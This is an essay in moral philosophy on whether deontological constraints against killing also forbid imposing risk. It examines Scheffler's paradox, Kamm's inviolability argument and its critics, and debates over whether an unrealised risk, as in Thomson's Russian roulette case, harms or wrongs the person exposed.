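# Whether the Reasons Against Killing Also Count Against Imposing Risk

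## What a constraint is and what it would mean to extend one to risk

In moral philosophy, a constraint is a prohibition on doing something to a person that holds even when doing it would prevent more acts of the same kind. The usual example is killing, since many people think it is wrong to kill an innocent person even to prevent several other murders. Constraints are the most distinctive part of deontology, the family of moral theories on which it is sometimes wrong to bring about the best available outcome. Under consequentialism, the rival family, whether an act is right depends on how good its results are, and the simplest form of consequentialism includes no constraints.

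Nearly all of the debate over constraints has concerned acts whose results the agent knows in advance. Surgeons, drivers and mine owners seldom know the results of their acts, which raise the probability that someone will die but usually kill nobody. Philosophers were late to ask whether the reasons against killing also count against such acts. *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, a research project outline from Stockholm University, quotes a 2011 remark that risk had not yet taken hold in moral philosophy as a topic in its own right.

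In an example from McNaughton and Rawling's *Deontology* (with names added here), Ben is about to kill two innocent people, and Ana can prevent this only by killing one innocent person herself. A constraint against killing forbids Ana to do it. It forbids Ben to kill too, but he is going to ignore it. A simple consequentialist thinks Ana should kill the one, other things equal, because then there will be fewer killings.

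Constraints apply to everyone, but they are agent-relative, which means that they give each agent a different aim. Ana's aim is that Ana not kill, and Ben's is that Ben not kill. Consequentialism also applies to everyone, but it gives Ana and Ben a shared aim, that there be fewer killings, and Ana serves that aim by killing when this prevents more killings. McNaughton and Rawling illustrate the difference with parents. If each parent has the aim of caring for their own children, a mother should look after hers. If all parents share the aim that there be as much parental care as possible, she should neglect her children whenever that would get more care out of other parents.

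A constraint need not be absolute. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Scheffler (1982) requires only that it hold in some cases where breaking it would prevent more breaches. An absolutist would not kill one person even to prevent a genocide. A moderate who would allow one killing to prevent twenty, but not to prevent three, still accepts a constraint.

### The paradox of deontology

If killing is so bad that Ana must not do it, it seems odd that she must not kill even when doing so would result in fewer killings. Scheffler isolated this oddity in a schematic case. An agent, A1, can harm a person, P1. If A1 refrains, five other agents, A2 to A6, will each inflict the same harm on one of five other people, P2 to P6. All six potential victims are equally undeserving of harm, A1 has no third option, and nothing else of moral importance depends on the choice. Harming P1 would be a minimising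 violation, an act that breaks a constraint once to prevent a greater number of breaches of it.

The natural reply, that harming P1 has some terrible feature such as treating him as a mere means, doesn't explain why A1 should hold back, because the world will then contain five instances of that feature. Scheffler argues that this is so whether the badness lies in what happens to the victim, in one human being's harming another, or in the corruption of the relation between agent and victim, since each will occur five times. The badness of violations is a reason to have fewer of them, but the constraint forbids A1 from harming P1 to reduce their number.

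Philippa Foot tried to dissolve the puzzle by questioning the phrase "better state of affairs". Outside consequentialist theory, she thought, the phrase has no clear sense when one of the outcomes includes an unjust act, so nobody need admit that A1 is choosing the worse outcome. Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, replied that the puzzle arises even without the phrase. We need only admit that fewer violations will occur if A1 acts, and that it is morally preferable for no violations to occur than for any to occur. The puzzle then follows from what he calls maximizing rationality, the idea that if a person accepts that a goal is desirable, and one of two options is certain to achieve it better, then other things equal it is rational to take that option. People reason this way about many things, whatever they think of consequentialism.

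A deontologist could try to refuse the second admission, but Scheffler thinks this would give up too much, and he seems right. An egoist who pursues her own advantage, even though fewer people will then manage to pursue theirs, faces no paradox, because egoism never presented everybody's success as desirable. A deontologist might similarly say that each agent morally ought to avoid violations, but that the total number does not matter. But if it did not matter morally whether violations occurred, it would be hard to explain why anyone should refrain from one that benefited them.

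So a defender of constraints has two options. The first is to keep the view that rationality consists in maximising, grant that violations are objectionable, but deny that this is the whole reason for the constraint and supply the rest. The second is to show that practical rationality involves more than maximising, and that constraints belong to that other part. Scheffler did not see how to complete the defence, though he did not claim to have shown that nobody could.

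### Three candidates for the missing reason

One candidate is the separateness of persons, the idea that each person has their own life to lead, so a gain to one does not compensate for a loss to another. Robert Nozick concluded that nobody may sacrifice one person for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* points out that even if gains and losses do not balance across lives, it is a further claim that whoever imposes a loss wrongs the person who suffers it.

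Another is inviolability, the status of a being whom others may not harm in certain ways, even to reduce the number of such harms. On this view, which Frances Kamm developed, if A1 may harm P1 to protect the other five, then others may harm any of the six for that purpose. If A1 may not, all six have the higher status, including the five whom other agents go on to harm.

Separateness and inviolability are victim-focused rationales, which start from what others owe the person acted upon. Agent-focused rationales start from the agent's relation to their own acts, aims or victims. Thomas Nagel emphasized aiming at evil, while Bernard Williams emphasized each person's special responsibility for their own actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) reports the longstanding objection to such views that an agent who avoids doing wrong herself while the world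 gets much worse seems too concerned with herself.

### Risk, probability and rights

A risk imposition is an act that raises the probability that another person will be harmed. A roofer who tosses a broken slate into an alley without looking imposes a risk on anyone walking there. If the slate misses a woman below, and she neither notices it nor changes her path, the risk to her was a pure risk, meaning one that causes no injury, fear or disruption. Pure risks are useful in argument because the risk itself is the only thing the victim could complain about.

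The size of the risk depends on the kind of probability. Epistemic probability is relative to someone's beliefs or evidence. The roofer, who knows that the alley is usually empty, might put the probability of hitting someone at one in five hundred, while a neighbour who sees the woman step out of a doorway might put it at one in three. Objective chance is a feature of the world that doesn't depend on what anyone knows. If the physical facts had already settled that the slate would miss her, the objective chance of its hitting her was zero from the moment it left his hand, and in the objective sense he imposed no risk on her.

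Objective probabilities also depend on how the act is described. Slates thrown into alleys in general hit people at a different rate from slates thrown into this alley on market day. A review in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, calls this practical indeterminacy a fatal defect. In the book under review, John Oberdiek adopts an evidence-relative view instead. *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm* explains that his standard is the evidence a reasonable person would use, which can include objective probabilities where they are available. Under this standard, the roofer's failure to look does not excuse him.

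To infringe a right is to act against it, and to violate it is to do so without sufficient justification. If the roof is on fire and the roofer must clear the slates to get a child out, he may infringe the woman's right without violating it. (The paradox uses "violation" more loosely, since whether A1 would have a sufficient justification is in dispute there.) The Stockholm University project concludes that an act's permissibility doesn't show whether anyone had a right against it. An act may be permissible because the other person had no such right, or because something justified infringing the right she had. The difference matters because her right is what would entitle her to defend herself or claim compensation.

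A constraint against killing could apply to risky acts in two ways. It might still prohibit only killing, but rule out acts that are too likely to turn out to be killings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example of this sort, about whether one may set off dynamite in a mine when the blast might throw a man in front of a runaway trolley, where his body would stop it before it reached five workers. Alternatively, the constraint might prohibit imposing the risk itself, so that the roofer has already broken it when he lets go of the slate. Five pure risks would then count as five breaches, whereas they would count as none if the constraint prohibited only killing.

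### Wronging, strength and minimising

"Is it wrong to put people at risk?" is several questions, and it is easy to mistake an argument about one for an argument about another.

A risky act wrongs the person exposed if she has a claim against exposure and the agent lacks sufficient justification for infringing it. The dispute is mainly over whether she has such a claim, which several rights theorists have doubted. On the Stockholm University project's reading, Nozick treated rights as absolute and took a right against a risk to be as strong as the right against the harm itself. Since almost everything people do carries some risk to others, respecting such rights would bring life to a halt. Judith Jarvis Thomson added that any cutoff between risks that violate rights and those that do not would be vague. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, agrees that an unqualified right against risk would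 drastically restrict freedom of action, but holds that an ethics of rights cannot dismiss risk imposition as insignificant.

A claim against being exposed to risk can be weak, and the argument from paralysis loses much of its force if it is. David McCarthy proposed that the strength of the claim equals the disvalue of the harm multiplied by its probability. If, for illustration, a death has a disvalue of a million units, a one-in-a-million risk of death supports a claim with a strength of one unit, and a modest benefit would justify infringing it. Everyone would have a vast number of weak claims, but it would still be permissible to drive to work. The Stockholm University project objects that the formula ignores the exposed person's attitude to risk. Someone averse to risk may have a stronger interest in avoiding a gamble than its expected disvalue suggests, and the project would let the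 strength of her claim vary with her attitude.

It remains open whether the claim is a constraint, that is, whether it forbids imposing a risk even to prevent more risk impositions by others. People tend to think, mistakenly, that granting a right settles this question, because, as Hurley (2013) observes in *Paradox of Deontology*, rights are commonly understood to bring constraints with them.

A version of Scheffler's case with risks shows that they need not. A1 can expose P1 to a one-in-a-thousand risk of death. If A1 refrains, A2 to A6 will each expose one of the other five people, P2 to P6, to a risk of the same size. If exposing people in this way ordinarily wrongs them, each of the six has a claim against exposure. Someone could accept all six claims and still conclude that A1 should expose P1, because then one claim is breached instead of five. Nozick called this kind of view, on which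 breaches of rights should be minimised, a "utilitarianism of rights". It may be mistaken, but it is consistent, and someone who holds it accepts that imposing these risks ordinarily wrongs people but denies that there is a constraint against imposing them.

The objection that A1 would wrong P1, and that one must not wrong people, works only if preventing breaches by others cannot justify a breach of one's own. A constraint asserts exactly this, and the minimiser denies it. On the minimiser's view, preventing five equal breaches is a sufficient justification, so A1 infringes P1's claim without violating it.

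A richer account of what is bad about exposure to risk does not help justify a constraint either. Oberdiek thinks exposure can take away safe options from which a person might have built a life. Claire Finkelstein thinks it lowers the person's welfare. If either is right, P1 has a definite complaint, but five people will have the same complaint if A1 refrains.

Answering no to the question about wronging would settle more, because a victim-focused constraint has no basis if P1 has no claim against being exposed to risk. An agent-focused constraint might survive, since an agent could have reason not to risk lives even if no particular person could object.

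A claim's strength does not determine whether it works as a constraint. A theory could give enormous weight to claims against tiny risks and still require A1 to minimise the breaches. Even a slight duty can work as a constraint. Most people think that someone who has promised to return a book on Tuesday should not break the promise to get two strangers to keep equally trivial promises of their own. On McCarthy's formula, the low probability shrinks P1's claim and the claims of the other five in the same proportion, so the balance is still five to one, as it was when A1's choice was about certain harm. If a constraint applies to killing but not to acts that only might kill, the smallness of the claims will not by itself explain why.

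## Killing one person to stop five killings

Frances Kamm developed the inviolability rationale using cases in which the agent knows exactly what will happen. In *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm*, Burri (2014) calls one of these the Murder Trolley Case. A killer has tied five people to a trolley track and sent a runaway trolley towards them. A woman is standing on a bridge over the track, next to a very large man. If she pushes him off, the trolley will crush him and stop before it reaches the five; otherwise, all five will die. She knows this for certain and has no other option.

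Most people think it would be wrong for her to push him. The survey Burri cites for this did not specify how the five got onto the track, but Burri, Kamm and Judith Jarvis Thomson all find pushing just as wrong whether a murderer tied them there or they got stuck by accident. The example includes a murderer so that pushing the man would be a minimising violation.

Kamm forbids the push, but she does count lives. Voorhoeve suggested in their 2009 interview, *In Search of the Deep Structure of Morality*, that rights might be like friendship, which a person can care about without trying to maximise it. Someone who drops one demanding friend to make room for two new ones doesn't care much about friendship. Kamm replied that rights are different. If we can stop either one violation or five without mistreating anybody, we should stop the five. So she cannot explain the constraint by saying that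 numbers don't matter.

### From the agent to the victim

When Kamm took up the problem, the usual answer was the agent-focused one given by Williams and Nagel, that if the woman pushes the man, she will be the one who kills. On Nagel's version, an evil that someone aims at is magnified from that person's own point of view, so from there it can outweigh greater evils that other people bring about. Burri objects that even if this is true, it could explain only why the woman has no duty to push the man, not why she must not push him. Nagel grants that pushing him would be better from an impartial point of view. He offers no argument that the woman's own point of view should take priority, and he doubted that anyone could offer a compelling one.

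Kamm raised a further difficulty for the view that the constraint against killing comes from a special concern that each agent should have with their own killings. Suppose a man has planted a bomb that will kill five people. He now regrets it, but he can stop the bomb only by killing a sixth person. The view implies that he ought to kill the sixth person, because he would then have killed one person instead of five, but Kamm thought it clear that he may not.

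The difference between one's own killings and other people's cannot explain this verdict, because all the killings would be his. Nagel's magnification doesn't help either, since it would magnify the five deaths as much as the one. Whatever protects the sixth person seems to protect her from the bomber just as it would from a stranger who came across the bomb. So Kamm turned from the agent to the potential victims, and asked what a permission to kill the sixth person would imply about all of them. (Bastian Steuwer has since argued that an account based on the agent's relation to each victim can handle the case after all.)

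An agent-focused theorist might try to avoid this problem by suggesting that the constraint covers only what the bomber does now, when he can either kill one person or let five die from something he did earlier. Thomson described a similar case, in which a doctor has caused organ failure in five patients and can save them only by cutting up a healthy sixth. Thomson concluded that the doctor is choosing between killing one and letting five die, and that he has no more right to kill than any other doctor.

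In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, Kamm (2013) describes a case to which this reply does not apply. The driver of a runaway trolley will run over five people unless he presses a button that topples a man from a bridge into its path. Thomson holds that a driver who takes his hands off the wheel kills the people he hits, so this driver would be killing now whichever option he chose. Kamm still thinks he may not press the button.

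Kamm also thinks the driver must not set off an explosive that will stop the trolley if a fragment will kill a bystander, even when there is no other way to stop it. He would not be aiming at anybody's death in that case. So the explanation of her earlier verdict may not be that he would be aiming at the man's being hit, whereas he doesn't aim at the deaths of the five.

These later verdicts are less secure than the one about the bomb. In a review of *Intricate Ethics*, Brand-Ballard complains that Kamm treats her own intuitions as fixed data even when she is separating cases that others would find morally alike. The exploding fragment may be such a case, since Kamm thinks the same driver may steer the trolley onto a side track where it will kill one person. She thinks it matters how a death comes about. Roughly, people may bring about a greater good that causes a lesser harm, but they may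 not use the harm to bring about the good. The verdict about the bomb does not depend on this distinction, and it is enough to defeat any account on which the bomber should aim to minimize the number of people he himself kills.

### The argument from inviolability

Kamm has stated her argument in several ways. Its premises are roughly these:

1. A person's moral status depends on what others may and may not do to her, and not on what anyone actually does to her.
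2. One part of this status is inviolability. A person is more inviolable the fewer the circumstances in which others may harm her without her consent.
3. Whatever inviolability one person has simply as a person, every person has.
4. If it were permissible to kill one person to stop the killing of five others, there would be more circumstances in which others may harm a person than if it were impermissible.
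5. Other things equal, more inviolable beings have greater worth.
6. People do have this greater worth.

Suppose the woman may push the man. By premise 4, there are then more circumstances in which others may harm a person, so by premise 2 the man is less inviolable. He differs from the others only in that he happened to be on the bridge, so by premise 3 the five on the track are less inviolable too, as is everyone else, including the woman. This would be true even if no trolley ever ran out of control. Richardson (2008), in *Discerning Subordination and Inviolability*, quotes Kamm's 1992 statement of this point: "It is the permission, not any actual violation of persons, that makes this so." Given premises 5 and 6, it follows that the constraint expresses the worth of all six people.

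The five on the track keep their status when the trolley kills them. The killer treats them contrary to that status, but it remains true afterwards that he ought not to have killed them. Burri compares this to the rules of an exam. The rule against cheating does not make it acceptable that a student failed to study. Likewise, the woman's duty not to push the man does not make it acceptable for the killer to murder five people. Brand-Ballard describes the preference that seems to lie behind this view as a preference for being "dead, but inviolable" over being "alive, but violable".

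This gives Kamm a reply to Scheffler, who argued that whatever makes a violation bad will be present five times over if the agent does not kill the one. Murders don't reduce inviolability, so five murders do not reduce it more than one does, and the woman would not preserve any of it by pushing the man. Richardson asks why a consequentialist can't take inviolability into account if it is a good. Kamm could likewise answer that the woman cannot promote it, because nothing she does can raise or lower it.

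A minimiser can still object that the killer will treat five people contrary to their status, whereas the woman would treat only one person that way, and that we should prefer the smaller number even though nobody's status will fall. Kamm has to answer that a person's status rules out killing him to prevent the five killings. Kamm's answer then depends on whether people have a status with that content.

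Woollard (2008), in *Intricate Ethics and Inviolability*, separates a modest use of the argument from an ambitious one. The modest use is to show that a philosopher can start from what victims are like, or from their rights, without having to conclude that agents should minimise violations. Woollard thinks the argument succeeds in this, and premises 1 to 4 are enough for it. She thinks the argument fails in its ambitious use, which is to give a positive reason for accepting the constraint, namely that people's status is higher with it than without it. This use also needs premises 5 and 6.

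Nagel cautiously came to accept the inviolability account in *Personal Rights and Public Space* (1995). A few years earlier, in a passage quoted in the Mises Institute's *Nagel on Libertarianism and Other Things*, he had imagined choosing between a significant increase in his likelihood of being murdered and the abolition of his right not to be murdered. He would take the increase. If this preference makes sense, people can care about premise 1's distinction between what others may do to them and what others will do to them. It also shows that a greater danger of death need not lower a person's status. But the danger Nagel imagines comes from murderers, who act impermissibly whatever he chooses, so we can't infer from his preference whether someone who knowingly endangers him treats him contrary to his status.

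### Being easier to save

Shelly Kagan agreed with Kamm that people matter more in one respect if others may do less to them. But he added in 1991 that they matter more in another respect if others may do more to save them. Kamm calls this saveability. In the trolley case, forbidding the push makes everyone more inviolable but less saveable. Premise 5 holds only when other things are equal, and here they are not, because saveability differs.

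Burri develops Kagan's brief remarks into a criticism of Kamm's solution to the paradox, though Kagan did not offer them as one. In Burri's numerical example, the reason against harming a person has a weight of 10. If the reason to save a person has a weight of just under 2, the reasons to save the five add up to just under 10, and pushing the man is wrong. Each person's importance is the sum of the two weights, just under 12. If the reason to save a person instead has a weight of just under 10, the reasons to save the five add up to almost 50, so the woman may push, and each person's importance rises to just under 20. By this measure, people matter more if others may kill one of them to save five.

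The weight of saving cannot go above 10, because the resulting morality could not guide anyone. A bystander would have most reason to push the man even to save just one person on the track. A second bystander would then have most reason to save the man by stopping the first. A third would have most reason to stop the second, and so on.

Burri admits that the matter is more complicated than the sum. Deliberation depends on how reasons compare, so if saving gains weight relative to not harming, people become less inviolable, even though the figure of 10 does not change. Burri still thinks the objection is sound. If Kamm treats the two kinds of importance evenly, people do not seem to matter more with the constraint than without it. If Kamm gives priority to the kind that goes with inviolability, she has to explain, without circularity, how one kind of importance can be more important than another.

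Kamm replies that status belongs to people as individuals. If someone ought to save you only because you are one of a large group, this reflects the size of the group, not your own status. She told Voorhoeve that a better test of your saveability would be how great a loss, short of death, one could impose on another person to save you alone from drowning. She gave the analogy of a household with a valuable jug and many knick-knacks. The owner might give up the jug to keep enough of the knick-knacks, but this would not show that any single knick-knack had a high status.

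Voorhoeve pointed out that the number of knick-knacks it takes may still indicate something about the value of each. Similarly, he suggested, a person seems more inviolable if others may kill her only to save more than twenty people than if they may kill her to save two. Kamm did not think this was straightforward. She cited Thomson's view that, when deciding whether to override a right, one should compare the right-holder's loss with each other person's loss separately.

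This answer seems to hurt Kamm's argument more than it helps. A morality could permit killing one person to save five but never to save one. Under it, as under Kamm's constraint, saving one person would never justify killing another, so compared pair by pair, everyone would be as well protected as they are under her constraint. If a permission that depends entirely on the size of the group saved implies nothing about anyone's status as an individual, it cannot lower anyone's inviolability, and premise 4 no longer supports the conclusion that the man on the bridge would lose status.

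Woollard offers a different counterexample, a principle she calls Save. It forbids killing people or allowing them to die, unless avoiding this would demand too much of the agent or every alternative involves killing or letting die at least as many people of equal status. Save requires sacrificing one person to rescue five, yet it protects each person as an individual. If the woman may leave the five to die, then nobody has the protection that Save describes, just as nobody has Kamm's inviolability if the woman may push the man. Like Save, Kamm's constraint takes account of numbers, since an agent who must kill either one person or five should kill the one. Kamm therefore still has to show that protection against harm is a better mark of worth than protection against neglect.

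### Whether people have this status

In 1996, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen made an objection much like Kagan's. According to Burri, he argued that Kamm had merely assumed that inviolability matters more than what he called unignorability. A person is more unignorable the fewer the circumstances in which others may let them come to harm. Lippert-Rasmussen later presented the difficulty as a choice between two unwelcome results. One is that Kamm's account is incomplete, because a person's status has several determinants. If minimising violations is permissible, people are less inviolable, but other determinants may make up the difference, so their status need not be lower overall.

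Kamm could insist that a person's worth derives from the specific status that rules out minimising violations. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that this would beg the question against anyone who does not already accept that such minimising is wrong. Richardson raises a similar worry, writing that Kamm's claim, stated baldly, "borders on the conclusory", as if morality had given people the status of being protected from consequentialism. He wants an account of inviolability that someone could understand without first rejecting consequentialism.

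Even if Kamm's appeal to inviolability begs the question, it can still show someone who is already sure that the woman may not push the man how the prohibition could be about him and the five on the track rather than about her. Woollard concludes only this much. But where people disagree about whether there is a constraint at all, as they do about risk, an appeal to inviolability cannot settle the disagreement without an independent reason to think that people are inviolable.

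Warren Quinn offered such a reason. In a passage that Burri (2016) quotes in *Personal Sovereignty and Our Moral Rights to Non-Interference*, Quinn argues that a person's body and mind are parts or aspects of him, so it is fitting that he should have the main say over what others do to them. Accepting a morality that let others kill or injure him whenever this was best overall would mean regarding him as "a cell in the collective whole". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights, Quinn thought that people have rights because it is fitting that they should, and that respect for rights is good because people have them. His reason therefore does not depend on which rules would make people most important.

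Burri thinks this is the best way to defend the inviolability account against Kagan. People are rational agents with ends of their own, and high inviolability makes each of them sovereign over their own body and mind. They are also sentient, which gives others a reason to care about what actually happens to them. When these considerations conflict, either may outweigh the other, depending on the case, which would explain why inviolability has limits. Nagel grants that preventing a great enough evil can justify murdering an innocent person, and the encyclopedia entry notes that a status theorist must explain how consequences can matter at that point if they do not matter before it.

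Michael Otsuka raises another form of saveability. He argues that sovereignty includes the authority to enforce one's rights as well as the rights themselves. If others may push the man to protect the five, everyone's rights, including those of the five, are easier to enforce, and people might be more sovereign overall. Burri accepts that sovereignty includes this authority but denies that it extends to rights against innocent third parties. Her answer is plausible. A person's authority over her own body gives her a claim against an attacker, but it is hard to see why it should give her, or anyone acting for her, a claim on the body of a man who was only standing on a bridge.

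But a status that rests on rational agency may cover too few people. Lippert-Rasmussen imagines five torturers who are each about to torture a newborn baby. An agent can stop them only by torturing a sixth baby. Common-sense morality doesn't allow this, although newborns are not yet rational. Their potential to become rational doesn't explain the verdict either, since the verdict seems the same even if a genetic defect means that none of the six will ever develop reason.

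Another worry is that some defences of this status infer that people have it from the claim that it would be good if they did. Van Someren Greve (2011), in *Wishful Thinking in Moral Theorizing*, calls this kind of defence curious. In the best-known version, Nagel argues, in effect, that there must be such a status because everyone would be worse off without it. Kamm comes close to this when she writes that being highly inviolable is in itself a benefit to us. In most areas such an inference would be absurd. For example, the fact that an afterlife would be nice is no reason to believe in one.

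In *Wouldn't It Be Nice If p, Therefore, p (for a moral p)* (2009), David Enoch agrees that arguments of this form are usually fallacious, but argues that with moral claims they are valid under certain conditions, which depend on the logic of the moral term involved. If he is right, Nagel's inference is not a mistake in principle, but it still needs the premise that people would be better off with inviolability than with greater saveability, which Kagan's objection puts in doubt.

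Kamm does not seem to need the inference. Voorhoeve asked her why, if inviolability raises our status, we should not make ourselves even more inviolable by forbidding a bystander to turn a trolley away from five people onto a side track where it will kill one. She answered that we do not make our status. Given what we are, "we either have it or we don't." She believes that some conception of the person underlies her judgements about cases, though she admitted that she could not yet articulate it. Her answer avoids wishful thinking, but it leaves premise 6 resting on intuitions about the same cases that the argument was supposed to explain. Nagel conceded that making this kind of value intelligible has proved extremely difficult, and the encyclopedia entry notes a slight resemblance to Jeremy Bentham's dismissal of the doctrine of natural rights as "so much flat assertion".

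### Where the argument depends on certainty

None of the six premises refers to certainty or probability. Premises 3, 5 and 6, about equality and worth, would need no change if nobody ever knew what their acts would lead to. Premise 1 even supports extending the argument to risk. If status doesn't depend on what happens to a person, then the killer treated the five contrary to their status when he sent the trolley towards them, and he would have done so even if the trolley had jumped the rails.

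Premise 2 is less clear, because it defines inviolability in terms of harm. If only harm counts, inviolability could not rule out imposing a pure risk that results in no harm. Lippert-Rasmussen prefers a broader definition in terms of negative treatment, because Kamm thinks works of art have a kind of inviolability but cannot be harmed. On his definition, exposing someone to danger might count even if she is not hurt.

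Certainty matters most in premise 4, which concerns killing one person and stopping the killing of five. The woman on the bridge knows in advance that her push would do both. If the push instead had only a one in a thousand chance of killing the man, she could not know beforehand whether it would be a killing. Permission to push him would then be permission to endanger him, not permission to kill him in the sense that premise 4 requires. Whether that permission would also make everyone less inviolable depends on a version of the premise that concerns exposing people to risk instead of killing them.

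## Russian roulette on a sleeper who is not hurt

In a case from Judith Jarvis Thomson, a man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping woman's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber under the hammer is empty. She sleeps on, unhurt, and never learns what happened. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, gives the gun a one-in-six chance of firing and makes the shooter the sleeper's housemate, who plays only once. If he told her about it the next morning, she might become afraid of him, buy a lock for her door or move out. Those harms would come from her finding out, but what he did matters even if she never does.

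Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, points to three signs that the shooter infringed one of the sleeper's rights. First, she or a bystander could permissibly have used force, even extreme force, to stop him. Second, punishing him, perhaps severely, would be legitimate unless he had a strong reason or an excuse. Third, no amount of pleasure, his own or anyone else's, could have justified what he did.

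Smith treats these signs as evidence, which other considerations could defeat. People may also use force to stop someone from burning down an empty museum, and states punish tax evasion, so the first two signs don't show by themselves that anyone in particular has a complaint. Here, though, the sleeper is the obvious person to have one. Thomson saw the appeal of saying that the sleeper has a right against the risk, but did not think that people have such rights.

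The permission to use force is puzzling. On most theories of self-defence, as Bowen notes, a defender may inflict harm only in proportion to the harm averted, and a bystander who shot this man would have averted none, because the gun was not going to fire. If exposing the woman to the risk was itself a harm, the bystander would have had a harm to avert. That harm would also be an obvious source of her right's strength, since many theorists tie the strength of a right to the harm its holder would suffer from a breach. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, calls this popular answer the Harm View. On this view, imposing a pure risk is wrong, other things equal, because the risk is harmful. Its defenders have to explain what the sleeper lost by being exposed to the risk.

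### What the sleeper might have lost

Finkelstein (2003) argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* that people prefer not to be at risk, and that thwarting this preference lowers their welfare even if they never notice. Oberdiek objects that if the preferences that matter are those of a fully informed person, "risk just disappears", because such a person would know whether the gun was going to fire. Bowen thinks Finkelstein can reply that a person can know all about a gamble beforehand without knowing how it will turn out. A woman who knew there was one bullet in six chambers would want the man to put the gun down.

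Bowen's own objection is that getting what one wants makes one's life better only if one wants it for its own sake. Suppose two people each want an apple. One can reach hers from the ground, while the other needs a ladder and luckily finds one. The second person has satisfied an extra desire, but her life has not gone better for it. The sleeper's desire not to be at risk seems to be like the desire for the ladder, since she has it because she doesn't want to get shot. Bowen allows that some people may want safety for its own sake. But then the shooter would harm only those people, and the wrongness of what he did doesn't seem to depend on whether the sleeper is one of them. In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou (2024) acknowledges that the desire-based view is widely unpopular but defends it against the charge that there is no such thing as risk-harm. Meeting Bowen's objection would also require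 showing that this harm explains the wrong.

Anyone who thinks that risk is a harm faces a further problem. Suppose someone exposes one person to a one-in-two risk of an electric shock and another to a one-in-four risk, and both receive the shock. If the shock is a harm of 100 units and each risk is a harm in proportion to its size, the first person suffers 150 units and the second 125. But they seem to suffer equally. Finkelstein replies that once the shock comes, it absorbs the harm of the risk. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, agrees, and compares the risk to a seed and the final harm to the plant that grows from it and includes it.

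Bowen answers that the same shock would then harm the two people by different amounts. Without the shock, the first person would have lost 50 units and the second 25, so the shock makes the first worse off by 50 and the second by 75. Finkelstein could perhaps accept this result, but she would still need to explain why the earlier harm stops counting. The natural explanation is that people mind the risk only because they mind the shock, and that is also the reason to doubt that the risk did any harm by itself.

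Oberdiek thinks the sleeper loses autonomy. Following Joseph Raz, he holds that an autonomous person needs an adequate range of acceptable options. A trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even if nobody goes that way, and Oberdiek thinks other risks do the same. In an example of his that Placani quotes, a bullet whizzes just past the head of someone who doesn't know about it. Oberdiek says this person's freedom to move safely was significantly restricted, since one move to the left would have been fatal. Placani finds this an odd account of what is wrong with shooting at people, because the victim of an attempted murder would hardly complain about losing the option of moving to the left.

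The account fits the sleeper even less well. As Bowen points out, she wasn't choosing anything. The shooter could have ended all her future choices but didn't, so he only risked taking away her autonomy. Playing roulette on a person in a coma (Placani's example) or a baby (Bowen's) would be no less serious, even though they have little or no autonomy to lose.

The review of Oberdiek's book in Jotwell describes a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient, where it could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient chooses to do. The risk is grave, but it doesn't make any of the patient's options less safe than the others. The review also compares a gun that will kill a man only if he sits still with a device that will kill him if he moves at all. The device rules out far more options, but the gun is plainly the greater threat if he intends to stay in his chair. The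 sleeper was in much the same position as the man facing the gun, because the main option that the revolver made unsafe was staying where she lay.

Placani thinks the sleeper's dignity suffers. Acting in order to harm someone treats her as a target, which expresses a lack of respect for her worth as a human being. Placani counts dignity among the basic interests people need to protect to carry out any plan of life. Someone can set it back even when the victim is asleep, unable to choose and unaware of the danger. In one of Placani's examples, a daughter aims a gun at her mother from a distance, intending to kill her, but doesn't fire because a car blocks her view. Placani thinks the mother is already worse off.

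Placani defends this only for people who impose a risk in order to cause the harm. She sets aside cases like the organiser who puts obstacles on a drag-racing course to make the race more exciting and would be devastated if anyone got hurt. The roulette player may be more like the organiser. If he wants the thrill of the gamble and is relieved to hear a click, he isn't aiming at the woman's death. Placani allows that reckless acts may damage dignity too, though she doesn't say which ones. Her account needs to cover this man, because his act has all of Smith's signs whether or not he hoped for a shot.

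### Whether the risk does the harm

Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, doubts that risk is a harm. He distinguishes core interests, such as those in life, health and freedom from pain, from secondary interests that derive from them. The sleeper has an interest in the man not shooting her, so she also has an interest in him not trying to and not exposing her to the risk of it. Perry has a strong intuition that setting back only a secondary interest is not harm. In support, he observes that we could keep deriving further interests, and that the more remote they become, the less inclined we are to think that interfering with them is harmful.

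To isolate the question, Perry assumes that the act sets back none of the victim's core interests, as it would if it subjected the victim to indignity. Placani objects that this assumes his conclusion, because she thinks the victim does suffer an indignity. But their positions are closer than this objection suggests, because Perry accepts that indignity can be a harm. They disagree about whether it comes with the risk.

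Thomas Rowe argues in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm* that the risk does no harm on either a subjective or an objective reading of probability. For the subjective reading, he imagines Beth playing roulette on Adam, who is sitting on a park bench and hasn't noticed her. She reasonably believes she has loaded one live bullet, but it is a blank, so Adam will be unhurt even if the gun goes off. Her credence, or degree of belief, that she will kill him is still one in six, so she imposes that risk on him in the subjective sense. Rowe argues that this credence, which exists only in Beth's mind, cannot set back any of Adam's interests. Oberdiek could reply that his standard concerns the evidence a reasonable person would use, not Beth's state of mind, but it is no easier to see how evidence about Adam could make him worse off.

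To examine the objective reading, Rowe imagines that Beth connects a loaded gun to a lottery machine with twenty balls. If ball 13 comes out, the gun will shoot Adam. Rowe asks when the risk harms him. It can't be when Beth sets up the machine, because there is no risk until she turns it on, or when the ball comes out, because the outcome is then no longer a matter of chance. That leaves the time when the balls are tumbling. But suppose a perfect predictor who knows all the causes at work can tell that ball 13 will stay in the machine. A guardian of Adam's interests who knew this would pay nothing to remove the risk, although it would be rational to pay something to remove a harm. If someone answers that ordinary people can't make such predictions, Rowe replies that the supposed harm now depends on what people know, which returns us to the subjective reading.

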